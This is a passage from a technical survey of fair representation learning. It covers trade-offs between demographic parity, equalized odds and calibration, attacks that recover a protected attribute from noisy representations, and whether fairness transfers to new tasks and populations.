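KINDER did clearly better on the tweets, while LEACE had the smaller gap on the biographies. Some dependence between Z and race remained on the tweets after KINDER. It was 0.46 on a kernel measure, compared with 0.56 to 1.10 after four other erasure methods. Results on hospital records varied a lot between runs. In one run, KINDER reduced the gap between races from 23.2 to 15.4 points, but averaged over three runs, the gap was 22.1 points with KINDER and 20.6 without it.

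### Adding noise to part of the representation

*FairNVT* adds noise only to the part of the representation meant to hold the protected attribute. Two small sets of extra layers on a frozen image model produce one representation for the task and another for the attribute. The method limits the length of the attribute representation, adds Gaussian noise to it, and joins it to the task representation. Penalties push the task representation to be independent of the attribute and the final predictions towards demographic parity. For predicting smiles in CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy was 93.1 percent and the parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 89.6 percent and 16.4 points for the same model without fairness measures.

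The probe results are a good lesson in how to read such tests. All figures are balanced accuracies for predicting sex.

| What the probe receives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attribute part, before noise | 99.0% |
| Attribute part, with noise | 50.2% |
| Task part | 68.6% |
| Both parts joined, with noise | 51.7% |
| The same, for a probe with ten hidden layers | 51.1% |
| Both parts joined, average of 5 noisy draws | 62.0% |
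| Both parts joined, average of 50 noisy draws | 92.3% |

The joined representation still contains information about sex because it includes the task part unchanged. A probe can predict sex from the task part alone with a score of 68.6 percent (the paper's text gives about 80 percent), and it could reach the same score on the joined representation by ignoring the noisy coordinates. The probes tested on the joined representation scored only 51 or 52 percent, which makes it appear almost free of information about sex, but they evidently failed to learn to ignore those coordinates. Adding hidden layers did not help. A hostile user could produce a parity gap of at least 37 points by dropping the noisy coordinates.

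The last two rows show a weakness of every method that relies on random noise. Averaging 50 independent draws for the same person reduces the noise to about a seventh of its original size, and sex becomes easy to predict again. An owner who releases a noisy representation should therefore draw the noise once per person, store the result, and return the same numbers for every later request.

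## The cost when groups have different outcome rates

Removing the protected attribute from Z can make predictions less accurate, even if the removal works perfectly. The loss depends mainly on how far apart the groups' outcome rates are and on whether the owner matches the groups overall or separately for each outcome.

### What each kind of invariance guarantees

As the first section stated, marginal invariance gives demographic parity and class-conditional invariance gives equalized odds. Both follow from one formula. If a classifier uses only Z and gives each value z some probability g(z) of a yes, the share of group a that receives a yes is

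$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=\int g(z)\,p(z\mid a)\,dz .$$

Under marginal invariance, p(z|a) is the same in both groups, so the integral is too. Replacing p(z|a) with p(z|y,a) restricts the integral to people with outcome y, which gives the true positive rate when y is positive and the false positive rate when y is negative. Under class-conditional invariance, p(z|y,a) is the same in both groups for each y, so both rates are equal across groups.

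Two groups can receive positive decisions at the same rate at one cut-off even if their distributions of Z differ. As Parikh and colleagues point out, equal rates for a single decision don't require invariance. An owner who also makes the final decision may be able to meet the same criterion with less loss of accuracy.

### A lower limit on the errors

Zhao and Gordon prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) that demographic parity forces errors when outcome rates differ between groups. Parikh and colleagues also credit this result to McNamara, Ong and Williamson's *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019).

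Let $\pi_a$ be the outcome rate in group a, and let q be the share of each group that receives a yes. A classifier can miss people who have the outcome (a share $m_a$ of the group) and wrongly mark people who do not (a share $f_a$). Then $q=\pi_a-m_a+f_a$, and the group's error is

$$e_a=m_a+f_a\ \ge\ |f_a-m_a|=|q-\pi_a| .$$

Adding up the two groups gives

$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |q-\pi_0|+|q-\pi_1|\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1| .$$

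The table shows the smallest possible errors when 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women are high earners. The last column assumes that two thirds of the people are men.

| Share of each group marked as high earners | Error for men | Error for women | Sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 16.7% |

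At least one group must have an error of 10 percent or more. The overall error is lowest in the third row, where all the errors fall on women. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small while the smaller group's error is large. If a yes meant a loan and the outcome were repayment, a fifth of all women in the third row would receive loans and then default, which can hurt them as well as the lender.

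If parity holds only approximately, the lower limit falls by the size of the parity gap. With a gap of 5 points, the error rates in the example must sum to at least 15 percent. The limit also holds if we replace the parity gap with the best possible adversary's score, because no classifier on Z can have a gap larger than that score.

The theorem applies to every method and dataset, but its baseline is zero errors, and real models already make many. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult dataset with an adversary, using several different weights for the adversary.

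| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between them | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

Men's and women's outcome rates in this data differ by 19.7 points, and the ordinary network's error rates for the two groups already sum to more than that. So the theorem alone does not imply that this network must lose accuracy to reach parity. The measured loss was small up to a weight of 5, which cut the parity gap by five sixths and raised overall error by less than one point. Increasing the weight to 50 hardly reduced the gap further and added 3.5 points of error. Calculating how much accuracy a particular model must lose to reach parity requires the transport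 formula of Xian and colleagues, described earlier.

Zhao extends the limit to numerical predictions. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' average absolute errors sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions. For example, if men earn $10,000 more than women on average, the two errors sum to at least $10,000. This minimum can be above zero even when the groups have equal averages. If the outcomes are −1 or +1 for men and −2 or +2 for women, with equal frequency, the errors sum to at least 1.

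### Equal accuracy

Zhao and Gordon also have a positive result. Applied to Z, it says that the difference between the groups' errors is limited by

$$|e_0-e_1|\ \le\ n_0+n_1+\Delta+P\bigl(h_0^*(Z)\neq h_1^*(Z)\bigr).$$

Here $h_a^*$ is the best rule for predicting the outcome in group a, $n_a$ is the error that even this rule makes, and Δ is the score of the best adversary. The last term is how often the best rules for men and women disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less. Marginal invariance makes Δ zero. If Z also determines the outcome exactly, and by the same rule in both groups, every classifier is equally accurate for men and women.

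These extra conditions can't hold when outcome rates differ. If men and women had the same distribution of Z, and one rule gave the correct outcome for everyone, both groups would have the same outcome rate. More generally, under marginal invariance, the remaining terms on the right add up to at least the difference in outcome rates. On Adult, the theorem's upper bound on the difference in errors is therefore at least 19.7 points, while the ordinary network's difference was only 11.5 points and the adversary barely changed it (see the table above). The result is useful mainly when outcome rates are similar, which is also when parity requires little loss of accuracy.

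### Why parity conflicts with equalized odds and calibration

Under equalized odds, the parity gap is the difference in outcome rates times $\lvert TPR-FPR\rvert$, as shown in the section on adversaries. If the outcome rates differ, the gap is zero only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Such a classifier is useless, because people with the outcome are no more likely to get a yes than people without it. Any useful classifier that satisfies parity must therefore violate equalized odds.

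Suppose a classifier labels 20 percent of each group as high earners and makes as few mistakes as possible. Among 100 men, it finds 20 of the 30 high earners and labels nobody else, so the TPR is 67 percent and the FPR is zero. Among 100 women, it finds all 10 high earners and wrongly labels 10 of the other 90, so the TPR is 100 percent and the FPR is 11 percent. The TPRs differ by 33 percentage points.

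The conflict is often milder for a less accurate classifier. If TPR − FPR has the same value d in both groups, equal rates would produce a parity gap of

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,d .$$

To cancel it, both rates must be lower for men by this amount. With d = 0.5 and outcome rates of 30 and 10 percent, the amount is 10 points.

Marginal invariance also rules out calibration by group when the groups' outcome rates differ. A score calibrated for a group must average to that group's outcome rate, but marginal invariance gives both groups the same average. If that average is 20 percent, the scores underestimate men's 30 percent rate of high income by 10 points and overestimate women's 10 percent rate by 10. A different shared average would change each group's average error, but the two errors would still be 20 points apart.

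Class-conditional invariance also conflicts with calibration, as Bayes' rule shows. Among people in group a with representation z, the odds of having the outcome are

$$\frac{p(z\mid Y=1)}{p(z\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}.$$

The first factor is the same for men and women, but the second is not. Take a z that is three times as common among high earners as among other people. A man with this z has a 56 percent chance of being a high earner, and a woman has a 25 percent chance, so no single score can be right for both. This conflict disappears only if Z predicts the outcome perfectly. Decisions made at a single cut-off are less constrained. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar that calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates.

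Zhao and colleagues point out that class-conditional invariance permits a parity gap as large as the difference in outcome rates, which reduces the lower limit on errors to zero. But it may still remove useful information. Parikh and colleagues explain that if men with a disease are usually sicker than women with it, matching the two groups of patients means giving the same Z to men and women whose disease differs in severity. A doctor could then no longer read severity from Z in the same way for both.

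### Tests on tabular data

Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions by training 1,860 models on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The results below come from the fair normalizing flows described in the previous section. They varied the outcome rates in the tabular data by using four versions of each dataset: the original, one with equal rates, and two that removed half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate.

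The table shows the results without half of those cases. Each entry gives the AUROC, the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap (the larger of the two differences in error rates), averaged over three runs. The protected attribute is race for COMPAS, a neighbourhood's share of Black residents for the communities data, and sex for the rest.

| Task | Outcome rates | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
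|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6% and 31% | 0.89 / 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.04 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 20% and 62% | 0.90 / 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.27 / 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 15% and 69% | 0.85 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.40 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 12% and 25% | 0.75 / 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.04 / 0.01 |
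| COMPAS | 24% and 54% | 0.71 / 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.10 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 21% and 31% | 0.84 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 8% and 16% | 0.85 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.04 / 0.01 |

The clearest case is the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation. Ordinary training gave an equalized odds gap of 5 points. Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it widened the equalized odds gap to 31 points and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional invariance kept the AUROC at 0.89 but left most of the parity gap. Deleting positive cases made the conflict worse, but even on the original Dutch data, where the outcome rates are 33 and 63 percent, marginal invariance gave an equalized odds gap of 27 points.

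The scores were also badly calibrated, by about as much as the argument about averages predicts. On the Dutch data, the average errors of men's and women's scores were 44 points apart after marginal invariance, close to the 42-point difference in outcome rates. On Adult, women's scores became almost unrelated to their actual chances. The slope that Parikh and colleagues used to measure this relationship should be 1, but it fell from 0.96 to 0.06.

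Marginal invariance did not hide sex among people with the same outcome. On the Dutch data, the best probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 over the whole population, but rose from 0.77 to 0.79 within an outcome class. This makes sense because matching the overall distributions of Z for men and women gives some women without a high-level occupation the same Z as men who have one, and this mismatch can be used to predict sex once the outcome is known.

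These results are weakened by the fact that the equalized odds gaps depend on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest TPR − FPR. At a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance widened the gap only on the Dutch data, from 6 to 22 points. On Adult, the credit data and COMPAS, the model made very few positive predictions at that cut-off, which shrinks every gap.

Second, the paper's figures for class-conditional invariance are inconsistent. Its list of individual runs shows equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, compared with 0.08 elsewhere in the paper, and AUROCs of 0.86 or 0.87 on the Dutch data, compared with 0.89. The lists may come from different settings. The discrepancy hardly changes the Dutch result, but it makes the improvement on Adult doubtful. On the communities data, class-conditional invariance did not reduce the equalized odds gap, probably because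 one group had very few positive cases.

### Smaller costs on chest X-rays

On the X-rays, marginal invariance lowered the AUROC by only about one point and narrowed the equalized odds gap, apparently because outcome rates differ much less between groups there. The table shows the results for the lung task as the weight on invariance increased.

| Weight on marginal invariance | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
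|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.839 | 14.7 points | 10.2 points |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 13.2 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 7.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.9 points | 4.8 points |

The equalized odds gap shrinks and then grows again. Presumably the ordinary model predicts yes too often for both sick and healthy men, compared with women, and moving towards parity first corrects this and then overcorrects. The formula above predicts the size of the overcorrection reasonably well. A 10-point difference in outcome rates multiplied by a TPR − FPR of about one half gives 5 points. The heart task followed the same pattern, with gaps of 9.2 points at first, 1.0 at the middle weight and 5.1 at the highest.

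This is good evidence that partial removal can help. At the middle weight, the model came close to equalized odds and halved the parity gap, with almost no loss in AUROC. But on Adult, the equalized odds gap was larger than with ordinary training at every weight, and on the Dutch data it stayed level only up to a weight of 0.1. Because the results vary, a model's owner has to try several weights and measure the gaps.

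The low cost on X-rays also partly reflects incomplete removal. Probes for sex had an AUROC of 0.98 after ordinary training and still had 0.62 to 0.64 at the highest weight. In a smaller comparison on the lung task, with the original outcome rates and one run per setting, two methods brought the probes close to chance in every setting. One was a variational method with an MMD penalty, whose AUROC for the disease was just over 0.80, and the other was an erasure method called Obliviator, with about 0.75. Ordinary training had 0.84. (Averaging repeated draws from the variational method revealed sex again.)

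Gradient reversal hardly removed anything. Probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the parity gap in the lung task fell by about half. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many benefits earlier studies attributed to invariance came from training that failed to produce it. That would fit the table, where the best equalized odds result came well before the strongest removal.

### When the outcome rates change after training

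A disease can become more common in one group while sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. The distribution of Z within each of the four groups (sick men, healthy men, sick women and healthy women) stays the same, and only their sizes change. Class-conditional invariance still holds, because it only concerns differences between people with the same outcome. Marginal invariance also depends on the mix of outcomes in each group, so it generally no longer holds.

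Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where groups had equal outcome rates, then tested them without retraining on data where the rates increasingly differed. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap fell from 5 to 3 points, but the parity gap grew from 1 to 32. Calibration worsened with every method, including ordinary training.

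The next section takes up other kinds of change, in which the people themselves also look different.

### The cost of distrusting the user

Some of the loss comes from changing the representation instead of the prediction, a loss McNamara and colleagues call the cost of mistrust. An encoder that protects people from hostile users has to restrict honest users in the same way. A trusted user with the original record and the protected attribute A could do at least as well on accuracy and fairness combined, and often better.

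*Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) gives two small examples. In both, an encoder gives two equally common kinds of record the same Z because the difference between them is informative about sex. If 70 percent of people with the first kind and 90 percent with the second have the outcome, using Z instead of the original record causes no loss, since the best answer is yes for both. If the shares are 30 and 50 percent, a trusted user would treat the two kinds differently, but someone who has only Z can't. When small changes in a record make only small differences to the probabilities of A and Y, the loss from using Z is at most proportional to the encoder's average reconstruction error. An owner can therefore limit the loss without knowing Y.

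On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also tried matching only the final scores instead of the representation Z. The parity gap was below one point either way, but the AUROC was 0.81 when they matched the scores and 0.71 when they matched Z. The equalized odds gap was large in both cases, at 26 and 31 points. Much of the loss in AUROC therefore came from producing a representation that others can use, while the conflict between parity and equalized odds came from enforcing parity itself.

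### If the recorded outcomes are biased

The errors discussed so far are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose an employer wants to predict who will do a job well and uses past ratings by supervisors. 30 percent of both men and women actually do well, but the supervisors overlooked two thirds of the women who did, so the recorded rates are 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women. A classifier that correctly identifies everyone who does well selects 30 percent of each group. Measured against the ratings, its error is zero for men and 20 percent for women, which together equal Zhao and Gordon's lower limit. In this example, the supervisors' mistakes account for all the error that parity appears to cause.

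*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) notes that measures that don't use past decisions, such as demographic parity, may be more suitable when those decisions were biased. Under equalized odds and calibration, the overlooked women in the example would count as people who did the job badly. In a test where Feng and colleagues falsified the labels of high-earning women, a fair representation corrected mistakes of this kind.

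The reply is strong when there is reason to think the true outcome rates are equal, and weaker otherwise. Breast cancer, for example, really is much rarer in men. If the supervisors had overlooked only some of the women, and the true rates were 30 and 20 percent, the two groups' error rates under parity would still sum to at least 10 percent. Biased records are a reason to distrust the measured errors, but one needs outside evidence, such as a second set of ratings, to know how many of them are real.

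McNamara distinguishes a second problem, in which the records are correct but the outcome results from long-term disadvantage. The Adult dataset may be an example, if its incomes are accurate but employers paid women less for the same work. A correct prediction then reproduces the disadvantage. McNamara's example is reoffending, where equal error rates could justify imprisoning one group more often. Measuring accuracy cannot settle whether that calls for parity, because the answer depends on what the decision should achieve.

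### Uses that call for parity

Some organizations want equal rates as a goal in itself. A company may want to show a job advertisement to men and women equally often, regardless of how each group has responded in the past. McNamara adds that parity is practical because it is easy to explain to people without a technical background and an outside auditor can check it from the decisions alone.

Marginal invariance also has an advantage specific to fair representations, which is that it guarantees parity for any later task. The accuracy lost depends on how much the groups' rates of the new outcome differ. Class-conditional invariance protects only predictions of the outcome that the owner had in mind, and an owner who releases Z for purposes that are still unknown has no such outcome. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance, and they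 recommend avoiding marginal invariance unless outcome rates are nearly equal. But class-conditional invariance works best when the owner already knows the task, which is also when a representation for other people's use is least necessary.

### Levelling down

Equalized odds has its own problem, known as levelling down, which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell raised in a 2023 paper. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90 percent of sick men and 70 percent of sick women. One way to equalize the rates is to lower the men's rate to 70 percent. The model then misses 20 more of every 100 sick men, and no woman is better off.

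Training for class-conditional invariance can still close a gap by harming men instead of helping women, because the adversary's loss rises by the same amount either way. The prediction term discourages needless harm, but only in proportion to its weight. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Their overall AUROCs for class-conditional invariance were within 3 points of those for ordinary training, which limits the total harm but does not show which group was harmed. A model's owner should compare each group's error rates before and after, as well as the gap between them.

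Marginal invariance can be worse because it may harm both groups. In the second row of the table of smallest possible errors, it would raise a perfect classifier's error rate from zero to 10 percent for both men and women.

The objection's seriousness depends on whether a favorable decision provides something scarce. If a company has a fixed number of jobs, each offer that one group loses goes to someone else, so lowering one group's rate can benefit the other. Correct diagnoses are not scarce, so withholding one from a man does not help a woman. For diagnosis, it makes more sense to improve detection for the worse-served group, for example by collecting more data on it, and to accept a remaining gap if the only way to close it is to miss more cases in the other group.

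## Whether fairness carries over to new tasks and populations

A data owner who releases the representation Z to others does not know what they will predict or whose records they will use. Most tests so far have used the outcome the encoder was trained on and people from the same dataset. Tests with new outcomes or new people have given worse results.

### Ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR on new tasks using the Heritage Health data, the insurance claims and physician records of over 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was being over 70. The training outcome was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of dying in the next several years, was above zero. They trained the encoder against an adversary for equalized odds on this outcome, then froze the encoder. They used about 20,000 other patients to train and test a small network, with no fairness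 term, to predict whether a patient had filed a claim that year for a particular group of conditions, and repeated this for the ten most common of 46 groups.

The encoder's loss had no term for predicting the Charlson index, because leaving it out worked better. The index only determined which patients the adversary compared, and the reconstruction term alone kept the representation Z informative.

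The table shows the equalized odds gap, defined here as the sum of the differences in the two error rates, in percentage points. The "Original records" column shows results for a network trained directly on the records. The next three columns use the internal representations of networks that predict the Charlson index: one with ordinary training, one with a fairness penalty on its predictions, and one with an adversary that receives only the prediction and the true index.

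| Claim for | Original records | Ordinary training | Penalty on predictions | Adversary on predictions | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous conditions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| Metabolic disorders | 51.0 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 47.8 | 43.9 |
| Joint disorders | 28.0 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 33.7 | 18.8 |
| Neurological disorders | 41.9 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 45.0 | 19.9 |
| Acute respiratory illness | 18.1 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
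| Heart conditions | 21.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 9.5 |
| Skin and autoimmune disorders | 32.4 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 15.5 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Other infections | 10.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Injuries | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 26.1 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 15.8 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and was only slightly less accurate than the other reused representations. The paper reports that LAFTR's average improvement over the original records was about 20 percent, but the figures for the individual tasks average about 40 percent. The penalty and the adversary on predictions were hardly better than ordinary training. Making one prediction fair evidently does little to make other predictions from the same representation fair.

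This result is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it. LAFTR's bound on the equalized odds gap applies only to the outcome given to the adversary, the Charlson index. Some gaps also remained large, such as the 44-point gap for metabolic disorders.

### Tasks unrelated to the training label

Many later papers report accuracy and fairness only for the outcome used in training. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, argue that this test cannot identify a good representation. Replacing any representation Z with g(Z), the yes/no answer of the classifier g trained on it, leaves accuracy and fairness on the training task unchanged. The new representation even looks safer, because a yes/no value allows only four yes/no classifiers, but it is nearly useless for other tasks.

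They therefore built a benchmark, TransFair, in which the encoder trains with one label and other people's classifiers predict four other labels. One half uses census data on 183,896 Californian workers, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The other half uses 218,415 Heritage Health records, with age over 60 as the protected attribute. The tasks in each half range from closely related to the training label to almost unrelated, and all are hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones. The table describes the health tasks. Its accuracies and parity gaps are those of a classifier trained on the original data with no attempt to make it fair.

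| Label | Agrees with the training label | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlson index above zero (training label) | 100% | 75.1% | 35.8 points |
| Metabolic disorders | 70.3% | 78.4% | 39.4 points |
| Neurological disorders | 63.3% | 81.4% | 24.2 points |
| Joint disorders | 61.9% | 79.4% | 17.4 points |
| Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 78.4% | 20.1 points |

Pouget and colleagues treat two labels as independent if they agree 50 percent of the time. This is strictly correct only if at least one of the labels is evenly split, but it is close enough here.

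All five methods tested, including fair normalizing flows, the decision trees of *FARE*, and the variational methods of Moyer and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the training label and much worse on the others. On some of the weakly related health tasks, classifiers trained on the representations meant to be fair had larger parity gaps than those trained on the original data.

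Removing information about age can widen the gap on a new task. Suppose the encoder keeps little more than a single bit that predicts the Charlson index, and that this bit is "yes" for 45 percent of older patients and 15 percent of younger ones. On the training task, a classifier that follows the bit has a gap of 30 points, down from the original 36. A user predicting the miscellaneous conditions has only the same bit, and following it again gives a gap of 30 points, compared with 20 for a classifier that can use the whole record. A limit on how well anyone can guess A from Z, such as a certificate, still holds here, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap on every task.

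When Pouget and colleagues trained the decision trees with the later task's own label, they got a reasonable trade-off on every task, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. Replacing the label with a reconstruction term helped the trees considerably on weakly related tasks and hurt them on closely related ones. Two other methods gained little from it, and on the miscellaneous conditions reconstruction was not enough to produce a useful representation. To get these results, the trees also needed up to 12,800 cells, and they generally lose their certificate with more than 200.

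The benchmark has only two datasets, one fairness criterion and one kind of later classifier, a network with a single hidden layer. Its results are still good evidence that an owner should test Z on several tasks before releasing it, including some only weakly related to the training label.

### Why no useful representation is fair for every population

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that an owner cannot guarantee fairness in a later population they do not know.

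Suppose a recruitment agency's encoder represents each candidate by a single bit, Z, and half of the men and half of the women on its books have Z = 1. Any classifier that uses only Z then satisfies demographic parity among the agency's candidates. When an employer advertises a job, the male applicants come mostly from a network of senior engineers, and 80 percent of the men who apply have Z = 1. The female applicants come mostly from a graduate scheme, and 20 percent of the women who apply have Z = 1. Each candidate's Z is the same as before, but the rule "interview if Z = 1" has a parity gap of 60 points among these applicants. If the only applicants were men with Z = 1 and women with Z = 0, the gap would be 100 points.

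In general, if a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, some people in one group get a yes and some in the other get a no. A population of only these people has a gap of 100 points. Any Z that distinguishes between people allows such a classifier, so only a constant Z is safe in every population. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds.

One of their illustrations is less convincing. The owner's data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants. They conclude that the owner's ratio is the wrong one for judging the branch's decisions. But demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' relative sizes does no harm by itself. The problem arises when the applicants within each group differ from the people in the owner's data, as in the recruitment example.

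A second theorem concerns two tasks in the same population. Suppose Z allows perfect predictions of high income, which 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women have, and of an illness that affects 20 percent of each sex. A hostile user whose task is to predict the illness could answer yes for high earners instead. For this to satisfy equalized odds, high earners would have to make up the same share s of ill men and ill women, and the same share t of healthy men and healthy women. But then the overall share of high earners would be

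$$0.2\,s+0.8\,t$$

for both sexes, which contradicts the 30 and 10 percent. Lechner and colleagues prove that this happens for any two different tasks unless both groups have the same outcome rate in each. (Opposite labels, such as "ill" and "healthy", have to count as the same task.) The theorem assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks and protection against every possible classifier. A user who honestly predicts the illness, and does so perfectly, satisfies equalized odds automatically.

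### What the positive guarantees assume

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that the owner has data from the population in which the later user makes decisions, so they don't contradict these results. Guarantees of equalized odds also assume that the owner has the later task's outcomes. Lechner and colleagues think the first assumption is rarely realistic, since university applicants differ between programmes and years, and loan applicants differ between branches.

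Their proofs allow the population to change in any way, but real changes are often limited. If the probability of any set of Z values changes by at most 5 percentage points within each group, the parity gap of any classifier can grow by at most 10 points. As the previous section described, class-conditional invariance still holds after any change in outcome rates if the distribution of people within each combination of outcome and group stays the same. An owner rarely knows in advance how large a change will be, but a user who has a sample of the new population that includes A can measure the gap again.

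For unknown tasks on an unchanged population, *Fair Representation* (2021) proves that two quantities limit seven kinds of unfairness, including violations of parity, equalized odds and calibration. The quantities are how well one can guess A from Z and how well one can predict the later outcome from Z. If A is impossible to guess and the outcome is perfectly predictable, all seven are zero, but this can happen only if the groups have equal outcome rates. The limits grow in proportion to how far each quantity is from this ideal.

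The guarantee is therefore weak for outcomes that Z predicts badly. The paper describes this as a minor drawback because nobody would probably use inaccurate predictions. That seems optimistic, since organizations do use weak predictors when they have nothing better. On the Adult dataset, an encoder trained with reconstruction and MMD but without income labels lowered a strong probe's balanced accuracy in predicting sex from 84.6 to 57.3 percent. Income predictions became fairer on six of the seven measures, but the paper states that some of the calculated limits were too loose to be useful.

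### New places and new photographs

A realistic change of population can still greatly reduce fairness. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify sex from one collection of face photographs, with race as the protected attribute, and tested them on another. The gap in the table is the average of the differences in the two error rates.

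| Method | Accuracy, same collection | Gap, same collection | Accuracy, new collection | Gap, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| Two adversaries (Zhao and colleagues) | 92.5% | 4.8 points | 73.5% | 7.3 points |
| An and colleagues, with LAFTR | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

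LAFTR halved the gap on the original collection, but its advantage disappeared on the new one. Similarly, an income model trained for fairness in California became unfair in other US states.

An and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how often certain kinds of input occur. Suppose a model has a gap of 1 point on studio photographs and 15 points on street photographs, in the same direction. If 90 percent of the training photographs come from studios, the overall gap on them is 2.4 points, but it rises to 13.6 points in a collection where 90 percent come from the street.

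A model that is fair for each kind of input separately stays fair when only the proportions of those kinds change. In tests on artificial images of coloured shapes, LAFTR remained fair when the mix of large and small objects changed and when the correlation between colour and shape changed. It failed when all the training objects were small and all the test objects were large. For such cases, An and colleagues have the model label images from the new population, then train it to give the same answer when those images are cropped or otherwise altered. The training gives extra weight to groups for which the model has few confident labels. This method requires the protected attribute for the new population, but not recorded outcomes.

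### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Sometimes the owner wants the test population to differ from the training population, because the training data are biased and the model should work well without that bias. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) distinguish this aim from two others, equal rates between groups and high accuracy on data like the training data. They argue that researchers often apply methods designed for equal rates to the other two aims without saying so.

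They describe the data with a causal model. Let D be a patient's true condition and Y the recorded diagnosis. An image contains features $X_D$, which the disease causes, and features $X_A$, which the protected attribute causes. In a picture of a skin lesion, $X_D$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if $X_A$ is no help in predicting the diagnosis once $X_D$ is known:

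$$P(Y\mid X_D,X_A)=P(Y\mid X_D).$$

Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this condition:

- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different, for example because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same condition differently, for example because the groups attend hospitals with different practices.

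Such differences can also be real and medically useful. Jones and colleagues assume in their analysis that the differences are spurious, but say that an expert has to decide this in each case.

### The argument that removal is futile on similar data

Let $Z_0$ be the representation from ordinary training and Z the fair one. Jones and colleagues call removal effective if it takes out information about A that ordinary training would have kept, so that in the training data

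$$I(Z_0;A)>I(Z;A)=0 .$$

They call it harmless if Z contains as much information about the diagnosis in the test data as the whole image does, that is, if $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$.

Removing $X_A$ can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. Removal is effective only if ordinary training would keep $X_A$, which it does only when $X_A$ helps predict the diagnosis, so the training data must be biased. A fair Z can depend only on $X_D$, so for removal to be harmless as well, $X_A$ must add nothing in the test data, which must then be unbiased. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the argument for image analysis and stresses that it does not depend on the type of network.

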